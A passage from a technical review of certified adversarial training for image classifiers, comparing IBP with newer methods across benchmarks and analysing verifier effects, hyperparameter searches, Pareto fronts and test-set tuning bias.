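| Training radius divided by test radius | 1, 1.25 and 1.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255; fixed at 2 on MNIST at 0.1 and at 1 elsewhere |
| α in MTL-IBP | 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255; 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 elsewhere |
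| Relative box size in SABR and STAPS | Usually the published value, raised in steps of 0.1 where this helped |

The L1 penalty adds the absolute values of all weights in the affine layers to the loss, multiplied by a small factor. Mao and colleagues also compared runs without it. In MTL-IBP, α sets the share of the certified loss. As *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* defines it, the loss is

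(1 − α) × (loss on an attacked image) + α × (certified loss).

Only the first three rows of the table apply to IBP, which leaves at most about a hundred combinations for any one dataset and radius. Kaulen and colleagues report that the grid search took up to 250 evaluations. It did not vary the initialization, the regularizer weight or the ramp-up length, which are meant to stabilize early training, so the benchmark cannot show whether other values would work better. A 2026 search that varied the regularizer weight and ramp-up length improved on the benchmark's results.

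Mao and colleagues trained on each dataset's training images and certified on its validation set, as earlier researchers had done. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the validation set is the usual 10,000 test images. They mention no other held-out images, so they apparently chose the settings on the same images they used to report the results, which probably makes the tuned figures slightly optimistic. They also ran every experiment with the same random seed, so chance could influence which configuration came out best.

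### IBP before and after

The table compares the published results for IBP with those from the benchmark. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Dataset and radius | Published, clean | Published, certified | Benchmark, clean | Benchmark, certified | Benchmark, certified, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84% | 97.95% | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.25% ± 0.03 |
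| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67% | 93.10% | 98.54% | 93.80% | 93.82% ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 67.49% | 55.99% | 55.32% ± 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 34.99% ± 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92% | 17.87% | 26.77% | 19.82% | 19.87% ± 0.19 |

Certified accuracy rose by 3.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 1.95 on TinyImageNet. The main run at 2/255 was somewhat lucky, since the mean over three seeds is 0.67 points lower.

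At 8/255, the three-seed mean is practically the same as the published figure from Shi and colleagues' best run and 0.57 points above their mean.

The published TinyImageNet figure is also slightly uncertain. Mao and colleagues and *Certified Training* both attribute 17.87% to Shi and colleagues, whose own result for CNN-7 in the architecture comparison described earlier was 17.64%.

### The verifier's share of the gain

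For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified the same networks with three verifiers of increasing strength. The last column gives accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier can certify.

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
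| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The retrained IBP network certifies 54.22% of the images with interval bounds, the method used for the published figure. Training therefore accounts for 1.37 points of the 3.14-point gain, and verification for the other 1.77 points, or 56%. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe the benchmark's improvements as comparable to algorithmic advances "with only implementation changes". That description omits the change in verification, which contributed more than training to the gain for IBP at this radius.

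The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, and the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

Even the 1.37 points from training may be mostly chance. If MN-BaB also adds 1.77 points to an average run, such a run would certify about 53.5% with interval bounds. That is only 0.7 points, or about one standard deviation, more than Shi and colleagues reported. The retraining used the same schedule, learning rate, training radius, initialization and regularizer weight as the original recipe. The main known differences in training are the L1 penalty and the handling of normalization statistics.

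Kaulen and colleagues' replication also suggests that the original recipe may already have been this good. Complete verification of their network could give any result between 53.21% and 57.50%, a range that includes 55.99%.

### What the L1 penalty adds

Mao and colleagues introduced the L1 penalty because networks trained with published settings often overfitted. They raised its weight until training and validation results roughly matched. The next table compares IBP networks trained without the penalty with the best result for any nonzero weight, both certified with the full verification procedure.

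| Dataset and radius | No penalty | Best nonzero penalty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.21% | 98.26% | +0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.56% | 93.82% | +0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.45% | 55.99% | +0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 34.36% | −0.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.04% | 19.82% | +0.78 |

The effect is clearest on TinyImageNet, where the gain is about four times the standard deviation between seeds. At 2/255, the difference is smaller than that standard deviation, so the search may have picked the penalty there by chance. At 8/255, the penalty lowered certified accuracy. This pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' observation of overfitting at small radii.

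### Causes that remain combined

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the new code and the stronger verifier made little difference with the original settings. Changes to settings other than the penalty then raised certified accuracy from 93.18% to 93.56%, and the penalty raised it to about 93.8%.

Mao and colleagues also lowered the training radius for this test, from the 0.4 used by Shi and colleagues to 0.3. A smaller training radius would also explain why clean accuracy rose by almost 0.9 points. No run changed the radius alone, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the older advice to train well beyond the test radius does not hold for this network.

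On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the schedule was 80 epochs, or 50%, longer, and the verifier also changed. Mao and colleagues give no interval-bound result for this radius. *Certified Training* reports little difference between verifiers for IBP-trained networks, based on the first 1,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues gained about half a point from complete verification on their older network. If the gain was similar here, it would explain nearly all of the 0.57-point difference between the two means, and the extra epochs would have contributed almost nothing.

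TinyImageNet has the most overlapping changes. The L1 penalty accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.95 points. The remaining 1.2 could come from the verifier, a schedule twice as long, the higher regularizer weight, the modified convolution or the normalization code.

Mao and colleagues stress that the effects of code and tuning are hard to separate, but the verifier's effect can be measured on its own. They released their trained networks, so anyone could check them using interval bounds, with little computation, and measure how much the verifier contributes to the results at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet.

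### How far the newer methods' lead shrank

For each dataset and radius, the table shows how many percentage points the best of SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP was ahead of IBP in certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Published lead | Lead in the benchmark | Lead in three-seed means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
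| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

The lead was already small at the two larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the remaining differences in the means could easily be due to chance. The lead is still large at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

At 2/255, nearly all of the reduction in MTL-IBP's lead over IBP comes from the change in verification. Training changes improved both methods by similar amounts, 1.37 points for IBP and 1.17 for MTL-IBP. If Mao and colleagues had kept interval bounds for IBP and MN-BaB for MTL-IBP, the lead would have been 10.19 points, close to the published 10.39.

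The lead may depend on the radius because the best settings do. At 2/255, MTL-IBP gives the certified loss a weight of only 0.01, and SABR uses a box a tenth as wide as the full perturbation box. At 8/255, the weight rises to 0.5 and the box to 0.7 of the full width, so both methods are much closer to ordinary IBP. Interval bounds certify so few images for these networks at 2/255 because training with such low values does little to tighten the bounds.

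Putting less pressure on the bounds leaves the network freer to learn to classify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, *Certified Training* compared the gradients of the certified and ordinary losses using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. Mao and colleagues found that networks with looser interval bounds consistently had higher certified accuracy at small radii, but they found no clear relation at large radii.

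Certified accuracy alone understates the benefit of the newer methods at 8/255. MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 54.28% and IBP 48.51%, a lead of 5.8 points, larger than the published lead of 4.4. At 2/255, tuning for certified accuracy lowered the clean accuracy of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP by 1.3 to 2.7 points, so part of their improvement in certified accuracy came from trading away clean accuracy.

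CROWN-IBP, the other older method in the benchmark, improved more than IBP on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy rose from 17.93% to 22.14%. It beat the tuned SABR and TAPS networks there, though it took three times as long to train as IBP. At 8/255 its certified accuracy fell from 33.38% to 32.59%, even with a complete verifier.

Networks with nearly equal certified accuracy can differ in which images they certify. At 8/255, each of the benchmark's six certified networks certifies between 32.6% and 35.4% of the test images, but only 22.7% are certified by all six, and 47.9% by at least one. Mao and colleagues stress the overlap, because if the networks certified images independently of one another, all six would have only about 18 of the 10,000 images in common, rather than the observed 2,268. They did not compare repeated runs of a single method, so some of the disagreement may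 come from the random seed rather than the training method.

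## Automated search over all training settings

Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP and three other methods with an automated search. It varied the warm-up, the ramp-up and the weight of the regularizers, all of which Mao and colleagues had kept fixed. On CIFAR-10, the search raised IBP's clean accuracy by about two to four percentage points but did not clearly improve certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, it improved both.

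Every network in the search started from IBP initialization and had batch normalization before every ReLU, so the results cannot show how much either contributes. "IBP" again means Shi and colleagues' recipe, except that the search could also mix the ordinary loss back in.

### Fronts instead of single results

Certified training can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Papers usually report one network per method, so a method can look better only because its developers chose a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues compare sets of networks instead.

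One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network from the same method dominates. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the front includes these three:

- 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy
- 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy
- 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy.

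None of these networks dominates another, because each gain in certified accuracy comes with a loss in clean accuracy. Shi and colleagues' published network, with 48.94% clean and 34.97% certified accuracy, is not on the Pareto front because the last network in the list is better on both measures.

The hypervolume measures the quality of a whole front. For clean and certified accuracy, it is the area of all accuracy pairs that at least one network matches or exceeds. A network with 70% clean and 55% certified accuracy covers an area of 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. Adding a second network with 75% clean and 52% certified accuracy increases the area by 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.026.

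### The search procedure

Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new configuration (a complete set of training settings) from the results of earlier ones. One run of the search has four steps:

1. Train networks with ten random configurations and measure their clean and certified accuracy.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each measure. This statistical model predicts the accuracy of an untried configuration and gives an uncertainty for the prediction.
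3. Train the configuration with the largest expected increase in hypervolume.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2 until 100 networks have finished training.

They ran this three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 networks for each combination of method, dataset and radius. The search accepted only networks above minimum accuracies, such as 40% clean and 25% certified at 8/255. For IBP, it took 96 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 758 hours on TinyImageNet, using one graphics card. The open-source CTRAIN library now includes the procedure.

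These are the ranges for IBP:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp-up | 10 epochs to 75% of all epochs |
| κ at the start of the ramp-up | 0 to 1 |
| κ at the end of the ramp-up | 0 to 1 times the starting value |
| Starting weight of the regularizers | 0 to 1 |
| Training radius divided by test radius | 1 to 2 |
| Weight of the L1 penalty | 0.00000001 to 0.0001 |
| Optimizer | Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
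| Initial learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Learning rate reductions | Up to two, after the ramp-up, with a searched factor |

AdamW and RAdam are variants of Adam. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and RAdam takes smaller steps at the start of training. The total training length was fixed at 160 epochs, or 260 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The first ten configurations of each run were random, so they give some idea of how much tuning IBP needs. The best of these 30 networks reached 90% of the final hypervolume at 2/255, 86% at 8/255 and 75% on TinyImageNet. With the initialization and batch normalization, IBP training can evidently produce a usable network without a finely tuned schedule. But the hypervolume depends only on the best networks, so it doesn't show how many of the random configurations failed.

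### A cheap verifier as a stand-in

Complete verification of 300 networks would take too long, so the search used incomplete verification, starting with interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP bounds on the images that remained uncertified, and finally the tighter CROWN bounds. Only networks on the resulting fronts went on to complete verification with the solver αβ-CROWN, limited to 1,000 seconds per image. If several networks on a front were nearly identical, one represented the group.

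To check the stand-in, Kaulen and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two kinds of verification across the networks on each front. A value of 1 means both rank the networks in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
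| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.76, but the value of 1.00 for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet comes from only two networks. The check also covers only the networks that the low-compute verifier selected, so it cannot detect good networks that this verifier rejected.

Such rejections are most likely for SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii, where their interval bounds are loose. At 2/255, the search required at least 40% certified accuracy under the fast verifier. The MTL-IBP network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark reached only 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds, although a complete verifier certified 64.41%. Unless CROWN certified many more images than CROWN-IBP, the search would have rejected this network. The search's results for the newer methods at small radii may therefore be too low, while its results for IBP should be less affected.

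### Results for IBP

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The last two columns show two networks that Kaulen and colleagues chose from each front for comparison with earlier work.

| Dataset and radius | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Search, higher clean accuracy | Search, higher certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85% | 67.49 / 55.99% | 71.40 / 55.54% | 69.18 / 55.99% |
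| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 52.59 / 35.09% | 50.98 / 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 17.87% | 26.77 / 19.82% | 34.24 / 20.79% | 32.12 / 21.60% |

The benchmark of Mao and colleagues is the fairer comparison because it also used a complete verifier. At 2/255, the search found a network with the same certified accuracy as the benchmark's and 1.7 points higher clean accuracy. Giving up 0.45 points of certified accuracy raises that gain to 3.9 points. The pattern is similar at 8/255.

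IBP's certified accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three settings, TinyImageNet. The network with 21.60% certified accuracy beat the benchmark's network by 1.8 points, about nine times the standard deviation Mao and colleagues measured between seeds, and its clean accuracy was 5.4 points higher. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the search did not significantly improve on earlier results. Its best IBP network certified 94.00% of the images, compared with 93.80% in the benchmark.

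### The newer methods at small and large radii

Kaulen and colleagues list the networks at both ends of each front. This table again gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29% | 69.18 / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13% | 76.33 / 60.94% |
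| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03% | 79.90 / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82% | 79.10 / 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33% | 50.98 / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72% | 49.73 / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68% | 54.93 / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55% | 51.87 / 35.74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79% | 31.92 / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
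| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13% | 40.61 / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45% | 39.75 / 30.67% |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP networks dominate every IBP network. Tuning all the settings did not shrink their lead over IBP in certified accuracy. At 2/255, the lead was 8.4 points in the benchmark and 8.6 after the search. On TinyImageNet, it grew from 7.9 to 8.9 points because MTL-IBP improved more than IBP did.

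CROWN-IBP gained the most certified accuracy at 2/255, rising from 57.11% in the benchmark to 60.94%, which roughly halves its gap to the best method. For this network, the search kept the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds at full weight until the end of training, as Zhang and colleagues had done earlier at this radius.

At 8/255, the best certified accuracies of the four methods are within one point of each other. On the combined front, SABR and MTL-IBP do somewhat better where certified accuracy is high, and IBP and CROWN-IBP where clean accuracy is high. MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP in clean accuracy also shrank. It was 5.8 points in the benchmark, at nearly equal certified accuracy, but in the search, two networks that each certify about 35.3% of the images differ by only 3.2 points.

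Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Consistent with this, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, also from 2026, averaged 35.78% certified accuracy at 8/255, practically the same as the best network in the search.

IBP's lead at the clean end of the 8/255 front is less certain, because the newer methods might have reached higher clean accuracy under a looser acceptance rule. SABR and MTL-IBP can usually raise clean accuracy by putting less weight on the certified loss, but this loosens the bounds, and the search accepted only networks that the fast verifier could certify on at least 25% of the images. At the certified end, the limit on SABR's box size may have affected its results. The search allowed boxes up to half the full width, while Mao and colleagues had used 0.7 of the full width at this radius.

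### Measuring the importance of each setting

The search changed many settings at once, so comparing two networks does not show which setting caused the difference in their results. Kaulen and colleagues analysed the trials with functional analysis of variance (fANOVA), which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (2014). fANOVA fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings. For each value of one setting, it averages the predictions over all values of the others. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance of the predictions, is the setting's importance.

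Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts these certified accuracies for two ramp-up lengths and two values of κ:

| | Ramp-up of 40 epochs | Ramp-up of 120 epochs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 33% | 34% | 33.5% |
| κ = 0.5 | 32% | 35% | 33.5% |
| Average | 32.5% | 34.5% | 33.5% |

The four predictions have a variance of 1.25. The averages for the two ramp-up lengths have a variance of 1, so the ramp-up has an importance of 80%. The averages for κ are equal, so κ has an importance of zero. The remaining 20% comes from the interaction between the two settings. Despite its importance of zero, κ still matters in this example, because the best result needs κ = 0.5 together with the long ramp-up.

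The scores also depend on the range searched for each setting. A setting that can ruin training at one end of its range gets a high score, even if all sensible values work equally well. For example, the search varied the learning rate by a factor of 10,000 but the warm-up by only five epochs.

Kaulen and colleagues calculated the scores separately for clean and certified accuracy. A setting that raises one and lowers the other can therefore score highly on both, even if it only moves the network along the same Pareto front. *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML* (2024) extends fANOVA to compute importance for different weightings of the objectives, which offers a way to detect this. With equal weights, a setting that exchanges one point of clean accuracy for one point of certified accuracy would score zero.

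### The settings that mattered

For IBP, the starting and final values of κ were highly important at every radius and on both datasets. Good networks were often trained with more weight on the ordinary loss than in earlier work. Kaulen and colleagues report that this extra weight went together with a longer warm-up and ramp-up. At 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, the training radius was also very important, and larger values gave higher certified accuracy.

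They publish full settings for three networks per front, one from each end and one from the middle. For several of these, the listed final κ is higher than the starting κ, which their search did not allow. The listed number is probably the factor by which the search multiplied the starting value. On that assumption, these are the values for IBP:

| Dataset and radius | Clean / certified accuracy | κ, start to end | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Regularizer weight | Radius factor |
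|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75.26 / 54.29% | 0.98 to 0.89 | 2 | 89 of 160 | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| | 71.40 / 55.54% | 0.77 to 0.51 | 3 | 67 of 160 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| | 69.18 / 55.99% | 0.26 to 0.18 | 1 | 75 of 160 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.20 / 28.33% | 0.96 to 0.72 | 3 | 148 of 260 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| | 56.87 / 32.83% | 0.70 to 0.50 | 2 | 129 of 260 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| | 50.98 / 35.35% | 0.71 to 0.46 | 4 | 163 of 260 | 0.43 | 1.47 |
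| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.24 / 20.79% | 0.93 to 0.93 | 4 | 51 of 160 | 0 | 1.40 |
| | 32.12 / 21.60% | 1.00 to 0.88 | 0 | 78 of 160 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| | 31.92 / 21.82% | 1.00 to 0.87 | 1 | 80 of 160 | 0.62 | 1.03 |

As expected, final κ falls along each front from the networks with the highest clean accuracy to those with the highest certified accuracy, but it never reaches zero, the value that Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues chose. On TinyImageNet, the two networks with the highest certified accuracy ended with κ near 0.87, far above the benchmark's maximum of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy used a κ near 0.5 and a training radius 1.47 times the test radius, whereas Shi and colleagues had seen little benefit from a factor of 1.1. A larger radius may help only when the ordinary loss keeps some weight, since the two settings have opposing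 effects on training.

The evidence for a longer ramp-up is weaker. The standard ramp-up takes half of training. At 8/255, the three listed networks spend between 50% and 63% of their training on ramp-up, but at 2/255 some ramp-ups are shorter than the standard 80 epochs and others are longer. On TinyImageNet, no ramp-up exceeds 80 epochs. Warm-up was longer than the usual single epoch in six of the nine networks. These nine are only some of the 33 networks on the three fronts, so the rest could show a clearer pattern.

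The regularizers' weight varies widely among good IBP networks. The TinyImageNet network with the highest clean accuracy has a listed weight of zero, yet it beats the benchmark's network on both measures. It also gives the ordinary loss a weight of 0.93, which may leave less for the regularizers to stabilize. The spread fits Shi and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy changes little for weights between 0.5 and 1.0, but it does not show that the regularizers are unnecessary. Retraining these networks with only the regularizer weight changed would test whether they are.

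For the other methods, Kaulen and colleagues report these patterns:

- **CROWN-IBP:** κ was important everywhere. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy also depended strongly on β, the final weight of the CROWN-IBP bounds, which needed to be high at 2/255 and near zero at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a smaller regularizer weight gave better results than the weights used before.
- **SABR:** The size of the small box was highly important everywhere, and the attack settings and the training radius also mattered. A longer ramp-up helped on CIFAR-10, while a shorter one helped on TinyImageNet.
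- **MTL-IBP:** α, the weight of the certified loss, was very important everywhere. At 2/255, better networks also had a longer warm-up.

The listed settings support the finding for SABR. At 2/255, SABR's ramp-up lasted 104 to 108 epochs, compared with the standard 80. On TinyImageNet it lasted 25 to 44, but those networks used boxes with only 0.1% to 0.2% of the full width. With boxes this small, there is less need to raise the radius slowly, so the shorter ramp-up may suit the box size more than the dataset.

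For CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, two of the three listed networks have regularizer weights below 0.1, compared with 0.2 in the benchmark. The third network has the highest clean accuracy and a weight of 0.30, so small weights are not favored along the whole front. The network with the highest certified accuracy certifies almost the same share of images as the benchmark (22.20% compared with 22.14%), but its clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher. The smaller regularizer weight may explain only part of that gain, because κ also changed.

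Some of the best settings lie at the edge of the search range, so values outside it might work better. For MTL-IBP, the best warm-up length was the maximum of five epochs at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, and the best α was the minimum of 0.001.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested how much tuning all of MTL-IBP's settings improves on tuning α alone. For the α-only search, they kept the published configuration and tried 20 values of α on CIFAR-10. The full search produced better networks at 2/255 but only roughly matched the α-only search at 8/255. They did not run the same comparison for IBP. Varying only κ in Shi and colleagues' recipe would show how much of the improvement comes from the ordinary loss.

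### Tuning on the test images

In the main search, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using the same test images on which they reported results. They followed earlier papers in doing so to keep the results comparable, although they call the practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random fifth of the training images held out for tuning, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test images.

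At 2/255, the networks tuned on the test images dominated those tuned on held-out images for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

Part of the gap may also come from a smaller training set. Holding out a fifth of the 50,000 images leaves 40,000 for training, so the networks tuned on held-out images had less data to learn from unless the chosen configurations were retrained on all 50,000.

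The search improved IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.07 points over the benchmark, and tuning on the test images could account for all of that gain. The benchmark's settings were apparently tuned on the test images too, but its grid for IBP was smaller, so the search's 300 trials had more chances to find a configuration that scored well by luck. The larger gains in clean accuracy are harder to explain this way, although they are probably also somewhat inflated.

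### Single runs and large batches

The search trained each configuration only once, so chance could put a mediocre configuration on the front or keep a good one off it. Kaulen and colleagues later retrained the selected CIFAR-10 configurations at 2/255 with three seeds each. When they averaged the runs, some configurations dominated others, so the averages no longer formed a front.

The effect can be as large as the differences between methods. If 20 configurations were equally good and their results varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best run would be about 0.56 points above the average. At 8/255, the best IBP and MTL-IBP networks differ by 0.39 points in certified accuracy.

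The 0.5-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use for significance is lenient for the noisiest methods. The largest standard deviation they found between runs was 0.5 points. With that much noise, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so single runs of two equally good configurations would differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time. Mao and colleagues measured a larger standard deviation, 0.68 points, for IBP at 2/255.

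The search kept the batch size fixed at 512 images to make full use of the graphics cards, whereas earlier work used 128 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Preliminary experiments showed that larger batches reduce accuracy, so the same search with smaller batches might find better networks.

The batch size also matters when interpreting the best ramp-up lengths. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 98 weight updates with batches of 512 and 391 with batches of 128. The longest ramp-up among the listed IBP networks, 163 epochs, has about 16,000 updates, only a third of the roughly 47,000 in the benchmark's 120-epoch ramp-up. Longer ramp-ups may have worked better in this search partly because they compensate for the larger batches, so the best lengths may not carry over to a batch size of 128.
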